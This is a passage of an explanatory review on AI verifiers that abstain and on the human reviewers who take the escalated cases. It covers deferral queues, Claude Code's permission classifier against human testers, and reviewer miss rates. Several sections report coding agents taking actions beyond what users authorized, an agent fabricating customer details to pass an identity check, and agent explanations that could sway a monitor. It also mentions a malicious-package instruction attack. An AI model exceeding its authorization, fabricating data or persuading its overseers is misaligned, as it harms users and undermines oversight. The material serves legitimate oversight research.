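Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Their algorithm decides whether a new post stays up for now, whether it joins the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next. A wrong provisional decision does harm until a reviewer reverses it. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody views it, so reviewing it no longer helps.

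In one of their examples, a new post arrives every period and a reviewer takes two periods on average to judge one. All the posts look alike to the software, so a fixed price per review sends either every post to the queue or none of them. If it sends none, nobody corrects any mistakes. If it sends all of them, the post that arrives in period *t* waits about *t* periods, and before long every review comes too late. The reviewer has time for half of the posts, but no fixed price can send only half of them to the queue.

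Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, looks at the queue instead. It adds a post to the queue if

β × expected harm per period without a review × lifetime ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting

Here "harm" includes removing a harmless post as well as keeping a harmful one. The constant β is 1/√(*K* × longest lifetime), where *K* is the number of post types. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed of review for that type. It picks the type with the largest product and takes the oldest post of that type.

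If the lifetime in the example is 100 periods and the expected harm is 1 per period, β is 0.1, so a new post joins the queue when ten or fewer posts are waiting. The reviewer is always busy, and a post in the queue waits about 21 periods. The average harm per post is about 60, compared with 100 without any review.

Their guarantee compares the algorithm with an ideal system that has the same staff but no delay between a post's arrival and its review. The algorithm's extra harm per period is at most of the order of √(*K* × longest lifetime). For a policy that reviews everything or nothing, the extra harm can grow in proportion to the lifetime itself. If lifetimes were a hundred times longer, the worst-case extra harm would be about ten times larger for the algorithm and a hundred times larger for the all-or-nothing policies. They also prove that no fixed, non-random rule, even one that takes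 the queue into account, can improve on the square root in every setting.

In a simulation, the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time. The algorithm's extra harm stayed close to zero, while policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

This assumes the algorithm knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice it has to learn this from reviews, and it learns nothing about posts that nobody reviews. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which 95% of videos are harmful but the algorithm starts with no reviewed videos. Because more text posts than videos are always waiting, reviewers never reach a video, and the algorithm leaves every video up. They solve this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose review would improve later decisions.

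*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a language model whose answers an expert can check. Its experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. In each round, one question arrives and the expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review. The queue has room for eight questions.

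If a review cost 0.25 and nothing else, the system should escalate every answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct. Once waiting counts too, the cut-off is lower. For the last round, where the calculation is simplest, their formulas give these values:

| Questions already waiting | Escalate if the chance of a correct answer is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | Escalation is impossible |

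The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by how many of 20 answers to the same question agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger of their two main models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A policy that treated the level of agreement as the chance of being correct had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best learning method.

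Improving the automatic system can also shorten the queue. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a customer-service chatbot that can use more or less computation on each request. Using less makes the chatbot cheaper to run but sends more requests to a human agent, who may not be able to keep up.

Other methods limit each reviewer's workload directly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases among several experts. Its test data are a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns during use what each person or model is good at, whereas most such methods estimate people's abilities from past data. It also keeps each one's long-run workload within a limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to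 Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) counts how many cases a person has already judged, because performance changes with workload. It also sets a minimum and a maximum for the share of cases that people handle.

### When the queue overflows

Limits on workload keep the cost of review predictable, but they may conflict with a limit on risk. Suppose an organization forbids automatic decisions on cases above a certain level of risk. Wang and Rachev prove that if such cases arrive faster than the staff can judge them, either the backlog grows without limit or the organization breaks its own rule. Changing the order of reviews or the way the software responds to the queue cannot solve this. The organization has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases. A verifier that could safely decide more cases would also help.

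Their result concerns the long-run average, so a team can get through a temporary surge if it has enough spare time afterwards. But a surge may come just when reviews are most valuable, because a change in the incoming cases can make the software less reliable and leave more of them for people to review.

Suppose B has 30 reviewers instead of 42. They can judge 6,300 of the 8,400 undecided actions each day, which leaves 2,100 unreviewed. If the unsafe actions are spread evenly through the queue, about 35 of those 2,100 are unsafe.

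| What happens to the other 2,100 | Result each day |
|---|---|
| They wait | The backlog grows by 2,100, a third of a day's work for the whole team |
| The software blocks them | About 2,065 safe actions do not run |
| The software lets them through | About 35 unsafe actions run |

Verifier A let 20 unsafe actions through with no reviewers. Verifier B makes no false accepts itself, but if overflow cases go through, B with 30 reviewers who never make a mistake is less safe than A. B needs at least 35 reviewers to be safer than A.

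The best choice depends on the consequences of a delay or a block. A coding agent can often wait an hour for permission to delete a branch, but a harmful post may reach most of its audience in that time. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a post keeps its provisional status while it waits, so if it expires in the queue, the software has in effect let it through or blocked it. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the language model's answer goes out whenever the queue is full, however unreliable it is.

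### Paying for a model's checks

When a model reviews the cases, they don't have to wait for a person, but the review takes extra computation. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. An agent had to complete each task while following rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. In one version the agent acted alone, and in another a planner chose the next step and a verifier with a copy of the rules checked each action. The verifier could reject an action up to three times in a turn, after which the last proposal went through.

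| Model and task | Completed safely, agent alone | Completed safely, with verifier | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0% | 0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it. Part of the increase comes from the planner, which the agent did not have when it acted alone, so verification itself adds less than the table shows.

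The increase per task also does not show how many tokens each safe completion takes. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the verifier raised safe completions from one to seven out of 150, and tokens per safe completion fell from about 8.7 million to 2.8 million. On shop tasks, safe completions rose only from nine to ten out of 345, and tokens per safe completion rose from about 2 million to 3.7 million. These counts are too small to settle whether the verifier was worth the extra tokens.

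Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped 94% of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. About 94% of that model's shop runs contained made-up customer or order details, but a check blocked an action in at most 188 of the 345 runs with either type of verifier, so the verifier must have missed many of these violations. In one run without a verifier, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 after the customer declined to give any details, and the lookup worked. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed program that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier lookup, which would use far less computation than having another model judge each action.

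Rejections also create more work, because the agent must try again and the verifier must check the new attempt. In most settings, the agent completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks in which a check had blocked an action. The rule that let the last proposal through after three rejections mattered little here, since only 28 of 1,980 runs reached that limit. Both models are small and failed most tasks even without a verifier, so a more capable agent might recover from rejections much more often.

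### What the verifier replaces

Whether abstention adds work depends on whether people reviewed the cases before. B decides 1,600 of the 10,000 actions. If people previously reviewed every action, B saves them 53 hours a day. If the software previously ran every action automatically, B adds 280 hours of review a day. B's error rates and coverage are the same in both situations.

A verifier with low coverage is most useful where people already check everything. In a hospital where radiologists read every chest X-ray, a tool that could safely clear one image in seven would reduce their work, even if it abstained on the rest. Claude Code's auto mode likewise replaced a default that required users to approve each action.

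Google's system for repairing software is another such case, because a developer must review every patch before it enters the codebase. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tried to spare developers the patches that were unlikely to work. They added two checks to an AI agent that fixes bugs:

- Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the chance of success. If this is below 50%, the agent does not attempt the bug.
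- After the agent finishes, software builds the program and runs tests. A language model then writes a description of what a correct fix should do, and a further call to a model judges the patch against it. Developers see only the patches that pass, or only those with the highest scores.

The checks were tested on 174 human-reported bugs, with 20 repair attempts for each. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test the agent had not seen.

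| Checks | Bugs with a patch to review | Chance that a patch works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug report only | 39 | 21% |
| Bug report, and the model approves the patch | 33 | 29% |
| Bug report, and the patch scores in the top 25% | 25 | 35% |
| Bug report, and the patch scores in the top 10% | 12 | 53% |

Without the checks, a developer would have to review about nine patches to find one that worked, compared with about two under the strictest checks. The first check also avoids running the agent on bugs it is unlikely to fix.

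But the system fixes fewer bugs. The agent produced at least one working patch for 47 of the 174 bugs, and the published rates imply that only about 17 passed the first check. Developers have to fix the other 30 or so themselves. The success rate leaves out this work because it counts only the patches that developers see. The checks are worthwhile if they save more time on bad patches than the lost patches would have saved.

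The trade-off was different for 50 bugs that automatic tools had found, such as memory errors. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it, so the system could discard any patch that failed the test. Half of the remaining patches were correct. Showing only the patches with the highest scores raised the share to 62%, but if developers looked at four patches without this filter, they had a 74% chance of finding a correct one. When a test has already removed most of the bad patches, a few more minutes of review can help developers more than another filter.

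## How often do human reviewers catch the unsafe cases passed to them?

Verifier A in the running example let 20 unsafe actions run. Verifier B accepted no unsafe actions but escalated 140, so B's whole system is safer than A only if reviewers block more than 120 of them. That is a reviewer catch rate above 85.7%. For any verifier that makes no false accepts of its own, the break-even catch rate is

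1 − (unsafe cases the alternative lets through ÷ unsafe cases escalated)

If reviewers caught 80%, 28 unsafe actions would run. B's system would then have a false acceptance rate of 14%, compared with 10% for A, even though B itself would have accepted no unsafe actions.

Reviewers could reach any catch rate by blocking more actions, so their false rejections matter too. B's queue contains 8,260 safe actions, so a 1% false rejection rate would block about 83 of them.

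### The Claude Code study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and auto mode's classifier, the model that allows or blocks Claude Code's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

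The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Having them check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

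Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Among those who met it after 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes such declines to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that led it to build auto mode. Part of the drop could also come from testers who approve prompts without reading them, since they get through more prompts and are more likely to meet the command late.

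If reviewers caught 13.6% of B's 140 escalated unsafe actions, about 121 would still run, six times as many as A lets through. B's reviewers might do much better than these testers, who were trying to write code and had no stake in the project. A dedicated reviewer has no other task and knows that a verifier could not decide the case. However, the actions B escalates may be hard for anyone to judge, whereas the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

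The comparison with the classifier is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own product, each tester saw only one planted command, and the published results omit false rejections by either side. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier account of auto mode, it called the feature "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

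Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of actions if 98% were safe, as in the running example. Users' settings are more informative. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

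To compare actual harm, Anthropic examined flagged sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if Anthropic's safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, such harm would be equally common across all sessions in both modes.

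The programmer Simon Willison (2026) replied on his blog, accepting that asking people for approval every few steps does not produce safe behavior but pointing out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package before running the project's tests.

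### Actions that only the user can judge

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on less obvious dangers. Its 128 requests made the user's goal clear but not the permitted targets. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because 36.8% of all the agent's actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues say these results do not contradict Anthropic's much lower miss rate on real traffic, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

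In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of three coding agents. The agents' own checkers approved 54% of unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit.

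Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Unauthorized actions approved, original request | Unauthorized actions approved, rule added | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
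| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger model would not have solved the problem. With the original requests, stronger models from the same companies missed just as many unauthorized actions in Codex and Qwen Code. The stronger Claude model missed only one of 24, but only because it gave no verdict on anything that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

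If a model with the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's study reviewed B's 140 unsafe actions, about 15 would run, slightly fewer than with A. At the catch rates Yang and colleagues measured on the original requests, between 76 and 130 would run. A human reviewer who did not know the user's unstated rules would have the same difficulty. The user knows those rules, so undecided cases that depend on the user's wishes should go back to the user, even though users are often the people most tired of prompts.

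### Why people miss rare dangers

In B's queue, only one action in 60 is unsafe. Psychologists have found that people often miss things that rarely appear, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

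Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained people, including radiologists and airport security officers, are susceptible too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is not the only reason their work is difficult.

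Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one explanation, in which people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond before they have finished looking. But when Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, detection did not improve. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, in moving displays, people need stronger evidence before they treat an item as a rare target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people that compared 10% and 50% prevalence.

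Demanding stronger evidence is partly rational. Suppose a reviewer notices something that is 20 times as likely in an unsafe action as in a safe one. If half of the actions in the queue are unsafe, this one has a 95% chance of being unsafe. In B's queue, the chance is only 25%. A reviewer of B's queue who wants to be right as often as possible should approve the action, but one who counts a false accept as much worse than a false rejection should block it.

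The laboratory rates can only illustrate the size of the problem, because they come from X-ray images rather than permission prompts. If B's reviewers missed 30% of unsafe actions, 42 would run, more than twice as many as with A. If a better verifier escalated the same 140 unsafe actions but only 140 safe ones, half of the queue would be unsafe. At the laboratory miss rate of 7%, about 10 unsafe actions would then run. A verifier that abstains on fewer safe cases may therefore make its reviewers more accurate as well as less busy.

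However, reviewers can still miss many dangers even when dangers are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The last column applies the game's miss rates to B's 140 unsafe actions.

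| Type of threat | Missed by players | Unsafe actions that would run |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting every file | 11.7% | 16 |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a scheduled task | 23.8% | 33 |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% | 47 |
| Reading files outside the task, such as passwords | 35.0% | 49 |

Players reached B's break-even rate only for obviously destructive commands. They did worst when a familiar command ran a harmful script. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

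Many players also blocked harmless commands. They blocked a routine command that deletes old build files in 45% of decisions. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Even blocking one in five would stop about 1,650 safe actions in B's queue. Dedicated reviewers would have more time than these players, but they would also see far fewer threats and work a much longer session.

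### What reviewers know about the verifier's decision

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases can be a poor guide to their accuracy on escalated ones. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that decides whether wildlife photographs contain an animal and defers to a person when it is unsure. On a balanced set of photographs, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers then recruited 198 people online, trained them briefly and showed each of them 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. When shown no message about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time.

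The photographs were harder, and these participants may have been less skilled than the earlier volunteers. Bondi and colleagues had also chosen the 80 photographs so that the model's best guess was wrong on half. Participants who did not see the model's guess were right 66.3% of the time on photographs it had guessed correctly, and 50.5% of the time on the others, no better than a coin toss. People and the model tended to make errors on the same photographs, so participants were least accurate when the model's guess needed correcting.

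Small changes in the message affected participants' accuracy. It rose to 61.9% when they learned that the model had deferred but not what it had guessed. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing the model's guess reduced accuracy on average. When the guess was wrong, participants who saw only the guess were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

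The improvement from announcing the deferral was small, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. Still, their results suggest telling B's reviewers that B abstained, but not which verdict it rated more likely.

Experts can also adopt the choices an AI system favors. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of several points, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

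Following the agent was not an error, because both options were defensible. But if reviewers read an agent's argument before they form a view, their verdict may not be an independent check. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad command. A review screen could also hide these explanations while still showing the facts needed to judge the action, such as who owns a file.

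### Does oversight make reviewers worse?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to follow a long plan, read large amounts of fast-moving output and foresee side effects, often while trying to finish their own work. Most decisions are routine, so people come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

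Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose the skills that review requires over time, because the agent now does the work that used to maintain those skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As an automatic system improves, people practice less often and are less prepared for the rare case in which they have to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals may produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users are likely to check even less carefully.

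A similar loop could affect verifiers. Suppose B's developer retrained it on the verdicts of reviewers who catch 13.6% of unsafe actions. About 121 of the 140 unsafe actions would enter the training data labelled as safe, and B would learn to accept actions like them. B would then abstain less often, and if the developer tested it against the same reviewers' labels, it would still appear to make no false accepts.

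Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan, which is much harder to follow. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that tired people may not read them and that a wrong explanation can mislead. A third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on user preferences may reward agreeable answers rather than sound ones.

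Anthropic's study supports the claim that reviewers' attention declines within a session, but a tired reviewer can recover after a break. A lasting loss of skill would be more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker and comes largely from other kinds of automation, short studies and people's own reports. Measuring it would require following the same reviewers for months and comparing them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

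### Improving the catch rate

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about design rather than safety, so the higher rate is evidence that users pay attention, but not that they catch most unsafe cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and the user reviews all the changes together. This suits reversible work such as editing code, but it comes too late for a command that deletes a database.

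Telling an agent at the start what it is allowed to change can keep some unsafe cases from reaching a reviewer. Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating these limits to each of their 128 tasks and reran them with all three agents. None of the agents proposed an unauthorized action in any of the 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with unauthorized changes. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users may not think of every rule in advance.

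Specialist reviewers can bring knowledge and time that an ordinary user lacks, but trained radiologists and baggage screeners still miss targets. People differ in how well they find rare targets, so the choice of person may matter as much as the job title. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work or have output quotas that discourage careful checks. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people in laboratory searches found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards, although prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

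Another option is to plant known unsafe cases in the queue. Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together. Only adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback improved detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

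Planting cases throughout B's queue until half of it was unsafe would also nearly double the number of reviews, because an organization would have to add 8,120 cases to the existing 8,400. Bursts are more practical because they raise prevalence for only part of a session.

Planted cases can also be used to measure the catch rate, even if they don't improve it. Ordinary review records can't be used for this, because an unsafe action that a reviewer approved looks the same as a safe one until something goes wrong. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, a reviewer who catches 20 planted cases out of 20 has a catch rate of at least 86.1% with 95% confidence, just above B's break-even rate. If the reviewer misses one, it takes 32 cases to show with the same confidence that the rate is above break-even.

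The planted cases must be as difficult as the real ones. Players in Wauters's game caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands but only 48% of the threats hidden behind familiar script names. Testing them only on the obvious commands would make them look good enough to review B's cases, but at their catch rate for hidden threats, more than 70 of the 140 unsafe actions would run.

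## Which cases are left undecided, and can abstention be caused on purpose?

An abstention rate is an average, so it does not show which cases a verifier leaves undecided. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard. A verifier that decides 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones has an abstention rate of 50%, and so does a verifier that decides half of each kind. If 80% of the cases were hard instead, the first verifier would abstain on 74%, while the second would still abstain on 50%.

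A verifier should abstain more on hard cases, because it makes more errors on them. But hard cases often come from particular groups of people, languages or types of task, so a low average abstention rate can hide a group that gets almost no verdicts. Abstaining can also make the remaining verdicts for a group less accurate.

### Why abstaining can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets that each contain a misleading clue. In one dataset of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for tubes instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

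Jones and colleagues sorted each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the misleading clue, which gave four groups of X-rays. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy in each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained much less:

- On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour, its accuracy fell.
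- On the X-rays and two other datasets, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier abstained on half of all cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

To see why, we can score each answer by its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with scores closest to zero. In the invented groups below, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

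| Average score in the group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the last group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so abstaining on the less confident ones lowers accuracy. Accuracy rises in the other two groups, but the gap between them still grows. Jones and colleagues prove that with symmetric curves of this kind, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the classifier is right more than half the time and lowers it if less than half.

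They also compared each classifier with a benchmark that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions evenly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this benchmark on the worst-performing group. The gap nearly closed when they trained classifiers to minimise error on the worst-performing group. That method requires group labels during training, and a developer of a safety verifier may not know which groups matter.

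More recent evidence only partly confirms this result. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images with written descriptions. They used one of the same datasets, photographs of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. One model decided 82% of the photographs overall but only 60% in the group it decided least often. In most tests on these photographs, error in the worst group was again above the benchmark. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, coverage was still uneven, but no setting had an error rate clearly above the benchmark.

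The usual confidence score in these tests was the difference between the model's ratings for its top two answers. This difference was larger when a bird matched its background, so the models abstained more on birds whose backgrounds didn't match. Using only the top answer's rating raised coverage in the least-covered group from 60% to 76%, but also raised the overall error rate from 7.3% to 9.2%. On the second dataset, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 percentage points.

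Adding random noise to a confidence score also evens out coverage across groups, because the noise is unrelated to group membership, but it makes the decided cases less accurate. Sahoo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing any fairer score with a noisy version of the old one. The new score did better than the noisy one on the bird photographs, but worse for one model on the second dataset.

A verifier that makes more errors on one group can usually equalise error rates or coverage across groups, but not both. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies the same error limit to every group and notes that groups with higher underlying error rates then get fewer answers. Such groups can differ by language. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), several multilingual models identified unsolvable mathematics problems about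 equally well in English, French and Greek. But when the prompt encouraged abstention, they abstained more often on solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

Uneven abstention can also help reviewers. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of choosing which chest X-rays to send to a person. When the system decided about 90% of the images, it sent a person 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, a condition present in only 3% of the training images. Collapsed lungs would thus make up a larger share of the reviewer's queue than of the original stream. Verifier B in the running example abstains on 84% of safe actions but only 70% of unsafe ones, so unsafe actions would make up a smaller share of its reviewer's queue than of the original stream.

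However, a queue dominated by one type of case can make reviewers less accurate. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. Participants may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In B's queue, the same tendency would lead reviewers to block more safe actions, but reviewers looking for a rare danger may behave differently from people sorting galaxies.

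### When a verifier fails on a whole type of case

Some verifiers work well on most types of case and fail completely on others. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. They ran each program on hidden valid and invalid solutions. Across 19 models, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

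In detailed records for nine of the models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. These programs gave verdicts rather than abstaining, but the pattern is similar. In separate tests of OpenAI's GPT-6-astra, about a third of the programs rejected every solution. If each task had a similar number of valid solutions, the other programs wrongly rejected only about 3% of valid solutions.

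A model may fail to detect that a checking program it wrote rejects everything. In one banking task, an agent had to process a credit card request. The checking program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the program, but never on a solution that used the lookup, and the program never accepted a complete solution in those tests.

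*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found gaps of this kind in programs that check answers to mathematics problems. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. A checker that rejects a rewritten answer has made an error, so nobody needs to judge the results by hand.

One of the four checkers gave a verdict on 87.3% of about 31,000 rewritten answers, and all of those verdicts were right. But it abstained on all 634 answers that were sets and all 2,062 that were unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3. It abstained on these because it failed to read them, not because its confidence was low. These two types made up about two-thirds of its abstentions.

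The perfect accuracy is also misleading, because a test containing only correct answers cannot produce a false accept. Xin separately tested answers that were off by one. The same checker rejected all of these when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because it ignored differences of up to 0.01%.

### Training a model on incomplete verdicts

Verifiers like these help train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the verifier abstains on an attempt, the developer can drop it, score it as a failure or escalate it.

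Suppose a model makes 500 easy attempts and 500 hard ones, and succeeds on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The verifier decides 90% of the easy attempts and 10% of the hard ones, and its verdicts are always right. Within each type, the verifier abstains on successes and failures at the same rate.

| Undecided attempts | Easy and hard attempts used | Apparent success, easy | Apparent success, hard | Apparent success, all |
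|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 450 and 50 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Scored as failures | 500 and 500 | 72% | 2% | 37% |
| Escalated to a perfect reviewer | 500 and 500 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Escalated to a reviewer who also approves 30% of failures | 500 and 500 | 81% | 42% | 61% |

Dropping the undecided attempts turns an even mix of easy and hard attempts into one that is nine-tenths easy. The model then gets little training on hard problems and appears to succeed 74% of the time instead of 50%. Reporting success separately for easy and hard attempts would correct the estimate but would not replace the missing training data. Dropping undecided attempts may also lead training to favour wrong answers that the verifier cannot read, if only readable wrong answers lower the model's score.

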